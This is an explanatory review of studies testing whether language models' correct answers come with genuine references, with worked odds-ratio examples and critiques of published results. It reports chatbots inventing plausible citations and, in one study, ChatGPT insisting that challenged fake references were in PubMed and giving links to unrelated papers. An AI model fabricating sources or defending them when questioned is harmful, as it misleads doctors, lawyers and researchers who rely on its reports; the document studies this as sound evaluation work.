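# Does a language model's answer accuracy predict whether its references are genuine?

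## What counts as a correct answer and a genuine reference?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. Doctors, lawyers and researchers ask these chatbots expert questions and often request a source, such as a journal article or a court case. The answer may be right or wrong, and the source may be real or invented. An invented source can have a plausible title, authors and page numbers even though no such work has been published. Doctors were reporting invented references by February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

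A sound argument can cite a source that does not exist, as happened in the English court case *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The claimant's barrister argued that the council had failed to consider relevant evidence, and cited a non-existent 2019 judgment against another London borough, Waltham Forest. The judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, called the submission itself "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", according to the trade publication Local Government Lawyer. The council's barrister suggested that AI was to blame, but Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reports that the judge could make no finding on this because the claimant's barrister had not given sworn evidence. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026) examines orthopaedic examination answers that were certainly written by a chatbot, and also reports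 correct answers with references that were invented or did not back the claim.

Is a model's reference more likely to be real when its answer is correct? And do models with higher answer accuracy (the share of questions they answer correctly) invent fewer references?

### How a chat model writes a reference

A chat model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* explains that in training, each token corresponds to a position in a mathematical space. Words that tend to occur together lie close to each other, so "dog" is nearer to "puppy" than to "dinosaur".

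A model answers from memory when it uses only what it learned in training, without searching or consulting documents. It then writes a reference as it writes any other sentence, producing title words and a journal that are likely for the subject and a volume number that is likely for the year. It doesn't check the finished reference against a library catalogue.

In *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023) asked ChatGPT how homocysteine, an amino acid, damages bone. Two of its three points were correct and the third was wrong. They then asked for references on the third point and got five papers, none of which existed. One, "Homocysteine and bone metabolism", was attributed to a real journal, with a volume, page range and number in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. That number belonged to a urology article about titanium staples, published in October 2002,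 the month given in the invented reference.

With retrieval, the system first searches a database or the web, then gives the model what it finds along with the question, and the model writes its answer using those documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. A model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* without retrieval relies on what it learned in training, which may be very little for an obscure case. With retrieval, the system looks up the case and gives the model the date.

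Many consumer chatbots can both answer from training data and search the web, which makes some studies hard to classify. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched browsing off and told three models to use training data only. Singh and Chandrasekhar used the ordinary ChatGPT web page and do not report whether it could search.

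### Marking the answer

Multiple-choice examinations are easy to mark because they come with an answer key, but a model can get some answers right by guessing. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (Dhaimade and Henderson, 2026) used an examination for specialists in gum disease with five options per question, so a blind guess would be right about one time in five.

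An expert has to grade answers to open questions, and needs a rule for answers that are partly right. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik, 2023), an agricultural scientist graded replies to 160 questions about crops as fully, partly or not correct. ChatGPT's accuracy was 13% if only fully correct answers count and 51% if partly correct ones count too. Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools, accepted accurate answers that covered only part of the question, but marked a whole response incorrect if it contained any factual error.

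### Grades of reference

A fabricated reference names a work that does not exist, while a misdescribed reference names a real work but gets details wrong, such as its authors or identifier. *Ten simple rules to leverage large language models for getting grants* gives an example of each. When asked for references for its best grant-writing tips, the free version of ChatGPT returned an invented paper with a DOI (a permanent identifier for online publications) that led to an article on worm development. The paid version cited a real article on grant writing but gave the DOI of a paper about brain cells.

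A reference is genuine if the work exists and a reader can find it from the details given. Many references with errors are still genuine by this definition, because a correct title usually leads to the paper even if the year is wrong.

A genuine reference may not support the claim it is cited for. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a response that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. A supporting reference is a genuine one whose content backs the claim, such as *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. Support also comes in degrees. Zuccon and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's page on soil pH for the claim that high pH reduces grain yields. The page explained soil pH in detail but did not directly address the claim. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based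 toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, a chatbot gave plausible safety advice in line with a real guideline but cited the wrong sections of it.

A reference that supports an answer may not be its source, because a model can generate the answer first and then cite a suitable paper. Faithfulness is the question of whether a stated source or reason actually produced the answer. The same question applies to the rationale, the explanation a model gives for its answer with or without references.

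### Why published rates are hard to compare

Researchers usually report a "hallucination rate", but they disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) reviews published definitions, some of which are broad enough to cover bias and plagiarism. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal, Emsley (2023) rejects the word, arguing that hallucinations are false perceptions and that the chatbot gave him fabrications and falsifications. Companies also differ in how they use the word. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, which is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

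Some definitions concern only whether the work exists and its details are right. *CiteCheck* (2026), which presents an automatic checker, grades real papers with wrong details separately from papers that cannot be found. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, call a citation fake if any key field fails to match, with some tolerance for name formats and for papers that first appeared as preprints. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a citation as fake if the work does not exist or if at least two of title, first author and year are wrong. Other definitions also consider the work's content. Singh and Chandrasekhar count fabricated references together with real ones that do not support the claim, and Dhaimade and Henderson put fabricated, inaccessible and unrelated citations in one class. References in such combined counts are best called failed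 references, because the total does not show how many were invented. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, add up penalty points for each faulty item, including when a paper lacks the keywords in the request.

The table applies these rules to two hypothetical references. The first has the title of a real paper that supports the claim, but the wrong first author and year. The second has every detail right, but the paper is about something else.

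| Work | Right title, wrong first author and year | Right details, unrelated paper |
|---|---|---|
| Zuccon and colleagues | Exists | Exists; lack of support recorded separately |
| *CiteCheck* | Minor hallucination | Exact |
| Shi and colleagues | Fake | Real |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Hallucination, but not fabrication | Fully accurate |
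| Singh and Chandrasekhar | Accurate, if the reviewer finds the paper | Hallucination |
| Dhaimade and Henderson | Partially correct | Critically wrong |
| Aljamaan and colleagues | 3 penalty points out of 11 | 1 point, if the keywords are missing |

A study's reported error rate can be several times higher if it counts any inaccuracy rather than only fabrication. Seifi and Seyfi found some inaccuracy in 55.0% of their 300 references and fabrication in 28.3%. The gap is wider in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, where 7% of 2,736 references were fabricated but only 49% were free of errors. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Magesh and colleagues count whole responses, so a false statement with no citation adds to their hallucination rate, but a study of reference lists would not count it.

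### Setting answers against references

To test whether correct answers and genuine references go together, a study has to record whether each answer is correct and whether its reference is genuine. The figures below are invented and describe a model that answers 100 questions, giving one reference per answer.

| | Genuine reference | No genuine reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
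| Wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 80 correct answers, 60 (75%) have a genuine reference, compared with 10 of the 20 wrong answers (50%). The odds of a genuine reference are therefore 60 to 20, or 3, for correct answers and 10 to 10, or 1, for wrong ones, which gives an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a value below 1 would mean that wrong answers had genuine references more often than correct ones.

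Even with an odds ratio of 3, a quarter of the correct answers in this example lack a genuine reference. A large number in the top left cell, which counts correct answers with genuine references, does not by itself show an association. If 70% of correct answers and 70% of wrong answers had genuine references, that cell would still contain 56 answers, but the odds ratio would be 1. A study therefore has to check the references given with wrong answers too.

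Checking references is slow, so researchers often check a sample. Singh and Chandrasekhar examined all 44 wrong answers and a random 44 of the 159 correct ones. Checking a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones distorts the overall rate of genuine references but, apart from chance, doesn't change the odds ratio. In the invented example, checking all 20 wrong answers and a typical 20 of the correct ones would give 10 genuine references for the wrong answers and 15 for the correct ones. The odds ratio is still 3, but the share of genuine references drops from 70% to 62.5%.

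Real data fit the table less neatly. One answer may have three references, only one of them genuine, so the researcher must decide whether to count answers or references. A model may also abstain by declining to answer or to supply a reference. A study that counts abstentions as "no genuine reference" groups them with fabrications, which makes a cautious model appear to invent references.

### Within one model and between models

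The table describes a single model and addresses the item-level association, which is whether the questions a model answers correctly are also those for which its references are genuine. The model-level association is whether models with higher answer accuracy have lower fabrication rates. For that association, each model contributes only one pair of figures, its accuracy and its fabrication rate.

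The relationship between accuracy and genuine references within a model doesn't determine the relationship across models, or vice versa. Suppose a second model answers only 60 of the 100 questions correctly, with genuine references for 54 of those 60 answers and for 30 of its 40 wrong ones. Its odds are 9 and 3, so its odds ratio is 3, the same as for the model in the table. Within each model, correct answers have genuine references more often. Yet the less accurate model has genuine references for 84% of its answers, against 70% for the other. A more accurate model could also have genuine references more often than a less accurate one, but equally often for its own right and wrong answers. Correctness would then be no guide to the references within that model.

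This can happen because comparisons within one model are between different questions, and some subjects have been written about far more than others. Different models also differ in their training, including post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Post-training may teach one model to leave out a doubtful reference and another always to give one, with little effect on how many questions either gets right.

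Most of the studies that measured both answer accuracy and whether references were genuine are small, so their odds ratios are rough estimates. A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. When the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, researchers call the result "not significant", which means the data are compatible with no association but don't rule out an association.

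For the 100 invented answers, the odds ratio is 3, with an interval from about 1.1 to 8.3. With 50 answers in the same proportions, the odds ratio is still 3, but the interval widens to about 0.7 to 12.6 and the result is no longer significant. Seifi and Seyfi had the same problem when comparing models. Grok-4 fabricated 50% of its references and GPT-5.3 27%, a ratio of 1.85, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.59. They attributed the non-significant result to limited statistical power.

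## What did the first studies to measure both find?

Researchers began checking ChatGPT's answers and references together within months of its release in November 2022. The earliest studies, all from 2023, tested GPT-3.5 or a similar model answering from memory. Most of the references did not exist, even in studies where most of the answers were correct.

### Medical questions

Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to Fake It*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2023. They wrote a question from the aim of each of 20 research articles that four leading medical journals had published at the end of 2022. After each answer they asked, "Do you have references for this?" They then invited the articles' authors to score the answers from 0% to 100%, with 50% as the minimum acceptable grade.

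Seventeen of the 20 answers received a grade, and the median was 60%. The graders found major factual errors in five answers and minor ones in seven others, leaving five with no reported error. One answer overestimated deaths from *Shigella* infection by a factor of ten. Another recommended injecting a steroid that patients should swallow.

The researchers planned to have experts rate how relevant the references were, but they couldn't find the first six articles they looked for, so they checked whether the references existed instead. Of the 59 references they examined (up to three per answer), 41 (69%) did not exist. Journal articles were the worst category, with 31 of 42 missing from PubMed, while both books were real.

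The fabricated references could not be identified from their wording. All 59 titles suited the question, and 56 references named a recognised organisation or an author who had published on a related topic. ChatGPT answered a question about haloperidol for delirium in intensive care by citing "Haloperidol in critically ill patients with delirium: a randomized, placebo-controlled trial", which does not exist. When the researchers challenged two other references, ChatGPT replied that both were in PubMed and supplied links, but the links led to unrelated papers.

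The questions were based on published articles that could not have been in ChatGPT's training data, which ended before September 2021. This may have lowered both the grades and the share of genuine references.

Gravel and colleagues posted their preprint on 24 March 2023. Two radiologists, Wagner and Ertl-Wagner (2023), followed four weeks later with a larger study, *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3*. They asked 88 questions from radiologists' daily work, 11 in each of eight branches of radiology. They call the model ChatGPT-3, but Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, describe it as GPT-3.5 in their text and as version 3 in a table.

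Wagner and Ertl-Wagner checked the answers against peer-reviewed papers and judged 59 (67%) correct, while the other 29 contained errors. ChatGPT gave 343 references, nearly four per answer. The researchers searched the internet for these references and found 124, but could not find the other 219 (63.8%).

Wagner and Ertl-Wagner also checked whether the 124 references they found held enough information to answer the question. Only 47 did, or 14% of all the references ChatGPT gave. Those 47 covered 24 questions. They report this as 37.5%, which fits a base of 64 questions rather than 88. The 64 may be the questions for which they found at least one reference.

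If only 24 questions had a reference that could answer them, then at least 35 of ChatGPT's 59 correct answers had no adequate reference. Its wrong answers didn't necessarily have worse references, because some or all of the 24 questions could be ones it got wrong.

Another medical study from 2023, *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, tested ChatGPT's judgement of which drugs prevent migraine. Its answers were reliable only for the best-known treatments, and 66% of its 115 references were not real publications. ChatGPT also produced credible-looking studies, sometimes with summaries, for drugs included as controls because they have no role in treating migraine. Fabricated references therefore accompanied false claims, but there is no separate count for true claims to compare them with.

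### Agricultural questions

The study of crop questions by Zuccon and colleagues, a preprint dated July 2023, did more to connect answers with references. They put 160 questions to the online version of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Agricultural scientists and growers had written the questions for a public test collection, which also supplies model answers and links to real sources. A lack of published work on the subject therefore could not explain a fabricated reference.

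ChatGPT was prompted for an answer and evidence, with full publication details. The agricultural scientist graded 21 answers fully correct, 60 partly correct and 79 wrong. Some of the wrong answers could have cost a farmer money. For example, ChatGPT recommended three herbicides for sowthistle, a common weed, but the weed resists two of them and the third fails in parts of the world.

ChatGPT gave 450 references, and 385 (86%) did not exist. As in the medical studies, the fabricated references combined real parts. The journals were often real and the volume matched the year, but the page range began or ended in the middle of another article. Some of the named authors were prominent medical scientists with no connection to farming.

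About 85% of the references that existed were Wikipedia pages. Zuccon and colleagues point out that Wikipedia was in ChatGPT's training data and that its page titles follow a standard style, which makes them easy to guess. So a model can cite a real page, such as "Soil pH", without having learned any research on the subject.

Fourteen answers had no references, although the prompt included a request for them, often because ChatGPT replied that it did not know the answer. In other cases it suggested where to search, or mentioned "a study by the University of California", which is too vague to trace.

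The researchers then checked whether each of 50 existing references supported the claim ChatGPT had attached to it, and compared the result with the answer's grade. They report percentages for the largest group, the 39 references that gave no support, and the table converts these to counts.

| Support from the reference | Answer fully correct | Answer partly correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
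| Full | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Partial | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| None | 7 | 18 | 14 | 39 |
| Total | 9 | 22 | 19 | 50 |

None of the five fully supporting references came with a fully correct answer. Asked how phosphorus affects soil carbon after a farmer introduces pasture, ChatGPT cited a real journal article that the expert considered very high-quality evidence, but its answer was wrong and didn't use the article or discuss phosphorus. In another case, ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page on powdery mildew but left out several ways to control the disease that were listed there.

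Two of the 9 references given with fully correct answers provided at least partial support, compared with 4 of 22 for partly correct answers and 5 of 19 for wrong ones. These shares, which range from 18% to 26%, fit the researchers' conclusion that support did not depend on whether the answer was correct, but with so few references the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

These findings cover only references that exist. Zuccon and colleagues do not report the total number of references, including fabricated ones, given for answers at each grade, so we cannot tell whether correct answers had existing references more often.

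We can make a rough estimate by assuming that answers of every grade had the same number of references on average. The 81 fully or partly correct answers would then have had about 228 of the 450 references, and the 79 wrong answers about 222. According to the table, 31 of the references in the fully or partly correct answers exist (14%), compared with 19 in the wrong answers (9%). That gives an odds ratio of about 1.7 in favour of fully or partly correct answers (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

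Even this wide interval is too narrow, since it treats references from the same answer as independent. The assumption of equal numbers is also doubtful, because the answers in which ChatGPT admitted ignorance and gave no references were probably graded wrong. If so, the wrong answers had fewer references than assumed, a larger share of those references existed, and the odds ratio is closer to 1.

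The counts are also inconsistent. If 385 of 450 references did not exist, 65 did, but the comparison with answer grades covers only 50. The preprint does not explain the missing 15, and its link to the raw files is an anonymised placeholder. Those 15 references could change the result, because the odds ratio would be about 0.9 if they all came with wrong answers and about 2.7 if they all came with correct or partly correct ones.

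### How often ChatGPT invented references in 2023

Walters and Wilder provide the best baseline for the period because they gave two models the same task. In the first week of April 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414.

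GPT-4 also cited real works more accurately. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong year or page number. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

GPT-3.5's 55% fabrication rate is lower than the rates in the radiology and crop studies, partly because of the kinds of work it cited. More than a third of the works it cited in the essays were books, and it fabricated only 23% of those. For journal articles its rate was 73%, almost the same as in Gravel and colleagues' study, where 31 of 42 articles (74%) could not be found. Both models fabricated 70% of the book chapters they cited.

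Walters and Wilder also compiled the results of six earlier studies, including those by Gravel and colleagues and by Wagner and Ertl-Wagner. Across all six, ChatGPT had fabricated 51% of 732 references, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%. Newer models can do much better; *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reported a rate of 7%.

Walters and Wilder did not grade the essays for accuracy, so their study cannot show whether GPT-4's lower fabrication rate came with better answers than GPT-3.5's. They noticed in a quick reading that both models still made obviously false statements. Five of the supposed literature reviews were written as original research, with invented methods and results.

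### Why two totals cannot show an association

Totals such as "67% of answers correct, 36% of references genuine" show that ChatGPT was better at answering than at citing, but not whether its genuine references came with its correct answers. They are therefore not evidence that accuracy and genuine references are unrelated or opposed.

To see why, suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 67 right, and 36 of the 100 answers have a genuine reference. These are the radiology figures, simplified to one reference per answer. We don't know the overlap, which is the number of answers that are correct and also have a genuine reference.

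Given these totals, the overlap can be any whole number from 3 to 36. The upper limit is 36 because only 36 references are genuine. Since 64 answers lack a genuine reference, at least 3 of the 67 correct answers must have one. The table shows the two extremes and a case with almost no association.

| | Smallest overlap | Almost no association | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, genuine reference | 3 | 24 | 36 |
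| Correct, no genuine reference | 64 | 43 | 31 |
| Wrong, genuine reference | 33 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, no genuine reference | 0 | 21 | 33 |
| Share of correct answers with a genuine reference | 4% | 36% | 54% |
| Share of wrong answers with a genuine reference | 100% | 36% | 0% |

The totals alone don't show how often correct answers came with genuine references. With the smallest possible overlap, nearly every answer with a genuine reference would be wrong, and with the largest, every one would be correct. The odds ratio could therefore be anything from zero to infinity, though neither extreme is likely in practice.

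In general, if *C* of *N* answers are correct and *G* have a genuine reference, the number that are correct and have a genuine reference is at least *C* + *G* − *N*, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *C* and *G*. With the same simplification, 51 of every 100 answers in the crop study would be at least partly correct and 14 would have an existing reference. Anywhere from 0 to 14 answers could be in both groups, so at most 27% of the at least partly correct answers would have an existing reference.

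The uncertainty is greater when each answer can have several references. Gravel and colleagues checked up to three references for each of 20 answers and found 18 that were genuine. Those 18 could have come from as few as six answers or as many as 18, so a researcher would need to know which answer each one came from before comparing them with the grades.

Higher totals narrow the range for correct answers but still don't show whether correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to have genuine references. Suppose a much better model gets 95 of 100 answers right and gives 95 genuine references. At least 90 of the 95 correct answers must then have a genuine reference, but anywhere from none to all of the five wrong answers could have one. Whether a genuine reference helps a reader spot a wrong answer depends on those five, so a researcher has to check each of them, as was done in a few later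 studies.

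## Are correct answers more likely than wrong ones to come with genuine references?

Two medical studies from 2026 checked references for right and wrong answers separately, with different results. Singh and Chandrasekhar found that GPT-5 gave sound references much more often with its correct answers to an orthopaedic examination than with its wrong ones. Dhaimade and Henderson found no such link for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in an examination on gum disease. Both studies counted failed references, which is only indirect evidence of whether a reference is genuine.

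### The orthopaedic examination

Singh and Chandrasekhar tested GPT-5 on 29 and 30 August 2025 with 203 questions from the 2024 Orthopaedic In-Training Examination, which American surgical trainees take each year. They put each question into a new chat and asked for an answer, a brief explanation and one supporting reference. GPT-5 answered 159 questions (78%) correctly.

A reviewer searched PubMed, Google Scholar and Google for the references given with all 44 wrong answers and 44 randomly chosen correct ones, with help from the hospital library for textbooks. The reviewer then checked whether each source directly supported GPT-5's claim, without knowing whether the answer was right.

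| | Supporting reference | Failed reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 37 (84%) | 7 (16%) | 44 |
| Wrong answer | 22 (50%) | 22 (50%) | 44 |
| Total | 59 | 29 | 88 |

The reported p-value is 0.001, so a gap at least this large would appear in about one study in a thousand if there were no association. Singh and Chandrasekhar do not give an odds ratio, but it can be calculated from the table. The odds of a supporting reference are 37 to 7, or 5.3, for correct answers and 22 to 22, or 1, for wrong ones, which gives an odds ratio of 5.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 14.4). The association is clear in this sample, but its strength is very uncertain.

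Singh and Chandrasekhar conclude that about one in three of GPT-5's answers cited fabricated or misrepresented evidence. That figure (29 of 88) comes from a sample in which half the answers were wrong, compared with only 22% in the whole examination. If the sample's 16% failure rate for correct answers holds for all 159 correct answers, about 25 of them have failed references. Adding the 22 failures found with wrong answers gives about 47 of 203 answers, or 23%.

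| Estimate for the whole examination | Supporting reference | Failed reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 134 | 25 | 159 |
| Wrong answer | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Total | 156 | 47 | 203 |

About 47 of the 203 references failed, or 23%. This corrected rate is lower than the 29% to 47% of references that ChatGPT fabricated in other studies, and it includes real papers that did not support the claim. Singh and Chandrasekhar's comparison of their 33% with those studies therefore doesn't hold. They take the similarity as a sign of a basic flaw in how such models work.

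The correction matters even more to a reader who checks a reference to judge an answer. In the estimate for the whole examination, 25 of the 47 answers with failed references were correct (about 53%), compared with 7 of 29 in the sample (24%). A failed reference is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it appears from the sample. Answers with a supporting reference were correct about 86% of the time, while the figure for all answers was 78%.

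Suppose a trainee rejected every answer with a failed reference. The trainee would throw out 47 answers, more than half of them correct, and keep 156, of which 22 would be wrong. The error rate would fall from 22% to 14%. Checking references would catch half of GPT-5's mistakes but also reject about one in six of its correct answers.

These percentages are rough because the reviewer checked every wrong answer but only 44 of the correct ones. The references failed for 7 of those 44, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8% to 29%. Across that range, about a third to two-thirds of answers with failed references would be correct, while the figure for answers with supporting references would stay between 84% and 87%. GPT-5 also answered each question only once, and a second run could have produced different answers and references.

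### Invented papers or unsupportive ones?

Singh and Chandrasekhar do not report how many of the 29 failed references were fabricated and how many were real papers that did not support the claim. The distinction matters because a false claim is less likely than a true one to be supported by a real paper, so even a model that never fabricated a reference would probably have more failures among its wrong answers.

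A wrong answer can have a supporting reference, as 22 did, because the reviewer checked the claim for which GPT-5 cited the source. That claim can be true even when GPT-5 then picks the wrong option. For instance, a paper may correctly describe a fracture without settling which of five treatments is best.

Fabrication may have caused only a small part of the failures. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which also concerns orthopaedics, found that 7% of references were fabricated. At that rate, about 6 of the 88 references in the examination sample would be fabricated, and the other 23 failures would be real works that did not support the claim. However, the tasks differ, because in that study ChatGPT answered questions about 70 recommendations in treatment guidelines and gave nearly eight references per reply, compared with one in the examination sample.

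Suppose GPT-5 invented three references for the 44 correct answers and three for the 44 wrong ones. Each group would then have 41 existing references, and the odds ratio for existence would be exactly 1. The groups would differ only in support, which would be missing from 4 of the 41 existing references for correct answers and 19 of the 41 for wrong ones. If instead all 29 failures were inventions, the odds ratio would be 5.3. Correct answers had supporting references more often, but the published counts fit both cases, so they don't show that correct answers had genuine references more often.

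Singh and Chandrasekhar report 29 failures, but their breakdown by type of source, which covers all 88 references, adds up to only 19: 5 of 12 clinical guidelines, 2 of 8 randomised trials, 4 of 17 cohort studies, 6 of 26 reviews, 2 of 20 textbooks and none of the 5 websites and other items.

The total of 29 is probably correct, since it appears in the abstract, the text and the main table, and is consistent with the p-value. If the true total were 19 and all ten extra failures belonged to wrong answers, the odds ratio would drop to about 2.0, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.6, and the result would no longer be significant. If the ten came from both groups in proportion, the odds ratio would still be about 4.

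### The gum disease examination

Dhaimade and Henderson used all 331 questions of the American Academy of Periodontology's 2024 in-service examination, which dentists take while training as gum specialists. They gave GPT-5 the whole examination in one prompt, which it answered in a single output. They also tested it by asking one question at a time within one continuing conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 also received the questions one at a time.

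The prompts asked both models for an answer, a confidence rating, and citations with a DOI, PubMed ID or permanent web address. One evaluator with specialist training searched for each citation, checked its details, judged whether it supported the information given, and graded it as completely valid, partially correct or critically wrong.

Dhaimade and Henderson then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with another variable, to test whether a valid citation predicted a correct answer. This reverses the direction used for the orthopaedic study, but with two yes-or-no variables the odds ratio is the same in both directions. The table gives their results as printed and their counts of invalid citations.

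| Model and format | Invalid citations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole examination at once | 135 of 262 (52%) | 0.69 | 0.37 to 1.27 |
| GPT-5, one question at a time | 105 of 328 (32%) | 1.36 | 0.38 to 4.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one question at a time | 18 of 322 (6%) | 0.88 | 0.48 to 1.64 |

In the text of their paper, Dhaimade and Henderson attribute the 105 invalid citations to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that they also tested on the examination. This must be a mistake, because they asked only GPT-5 and Claude for citations.

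"Invalid" seems to include every citation that wasn't fully verified, not just the critically wrong ones. A chart in the paper shows about two-thirds of GPT-5's citations in the one-at-a-time format as fully verified, and the 105 invalid ones make up the remaining third. Under that definition, a citation to a real, relevant paper would be invalid if it gave the wrong page number. Such errors may have little to do with whether GPT-5 answered correctly, and including them would push the odds ratio towards 1.

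All three intervals include 1, and Dhaimade and Henderson conclude that "citation validity was independent of answer accuracy". But under the widest interval, the odds of a genuine reference could be nearly five times as high for correct answers as for wrong ones, or well under half as high.

The other two intervals are more informative. Their upper limits, 1.27 and 1.64, are below 1.9, the lower limit in the orthopaedic study. The odds ratio of 0.69 in the whole-examination format means that about 47% of correct answers had valid citations, compared with 56% of wrong ones. The data are compatible with no difference or a modest one in either direction, but not with a gap like the one in the orthopaedic sample.

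### Two rows that do not fit their labels

The widths of these intervals suggest an error in the published table. The width of an odds ratio's interval depends on four counts: correct answers with valid (*a*) and invalid (*b*) citations, and wrong answers with valid (*c*) and invalid (*d*) citations. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error, which measures the chance variation in an estimate, is √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

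The smallest count has the most influence on the standard error. In the orthopaedic study, the counts are 37, 7, 22 and 22, which gives a standard error of 0.51. The 7 contributes more than half of the sum under the square root.

Claude gave only 18 invalid citations across its right and wrong answers. The standard error is smallest if they split evenly, nine and nine, and it is still at least 0.47 in that case. GPT-5 gave far more invalid citations, so its standard errors should be smaller. We can compare both predictions with the standard errors implied by the printed intervals.

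| Printed label | Standard error from the printed interval | Standard error expected from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole examination at once | 0.32 | About 0.3 |
| GPT-5, one question at a time | 0.66 | About 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one question at a time | 0.32 | At least 0.47 |

The row labelled Claude is too precise to be Claude's, and the one-at-a-time row labelled GPT-5 is about twice as imprecise as it should be. Claude's totals explain the GPT-5 row. Claude gave 322 citations that the evaluator could score. If 280 of them came with correct answers, which matches Claude's 87% accuracy on the whole examination, and the invalid ones included 15 with correct answers and 3 with wrong ones, the odds ratio is 1.359, with an interval from 0.376 to 4.909. These figures match the GPT-5 row exactly.

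The simplest explanation is that the last two labels were swapped. Claude's odds ratio would then be 1.36, and GPT-5's for questions asked one at a time would be 0.88. The GPT-5 figure is less certain. GPT-5 gave 52 wrong answers in that format, and no division of its 105 invalid citations between right and wrong answers reproduces the 0.88 row exactly. A sample of 264 answers does reproduce it, and that is about the size of the sample from the whole-examination format. Dhaimade and Henderson's supplementary dataset lists every answer with its citation score, so it could show which label belongs to each row.

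If the wide interval is Claude's, the study provides very little information about that model. At the upper limit, about 4% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones would have invalid citations. At the lower limit, about 6% and 2% would. The estimate depends on the three wrong answers with invalid citations. With the same totals, four such answers would give an odds ratio of 2.0, and two would give 0.8.

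### Why the two studies may disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5's odds ratio of 5.3 and the orthopaedic odds ratio of 0.69. If the true odds ratios were equal, a gap this wide would arise less than once in a thousand comparisons, or about three times in a thousand if 0.88 is used instead of 0.69. Claude's interval, however, is wide enough to overlap with the orthopaedic result.

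A change in GPT-5 between the two studies is also an unlikely cause. Dhaimade and Henderson posted their preprint on 17 October 2025, so they must have tested GPT-5 within about ten weeks of its release, close to the date of the orthopaedic test. Its accuracy was similar in both studies, at 78% in orthopaedics and 78% to 84% on gum disease.

The reviewers in the two studies may have judged support differently. In the orthopaedic study, GPT-5 wrote a brief explanation, and the reviewer checked the reference against a specific claim. The instructions that Dhaimade and Henderson describe asked for no explanation, so their evaluator may often have had only the chosen option and a citation to compare, and may have accepted a paper on the right subject even when the option was wrong. If so, the orthopaedic association would mostly reflect whether the references supported the claims, and the gum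 disease result would be closer to a test of whether the references were real and relevant.

In the 2023 crop study, support was about as common with wrong answers as with right ones. This does not fit the idea that scoring support favours correct answers, but it is weak evidence because the comparison used few references from a much older model.

Dhaimade and Henderson classed 126 of the 331 gum disease questions as author-specific, meaning that they named a researcher, study or trial and so supplied part of the reference. If a question asks what a named trial found, a model can cite that trial correctly and still misreport the finding. All the models cited more accurately on author-specific questions than on general factual ones. Author-specific questions would weaken any link between knowing the answer and giving a genuine reference. Repeating the regression on the 186 general factual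 questions alone would test this explanation.

The results by subject also suggest that good citations and good answers did not always go together. Citations were relatively poor in both pharmacology and diagnosis, but the models gave some of their best answers in pharmacology and some of their worst in diagnosis. GPT-5 answered 32 of 36 pharmacology questions correctly when asked one at a time, and Claude answered 35. In diagnosis, GPT-5 answered only 19 of 29 correctly and Claude 18.

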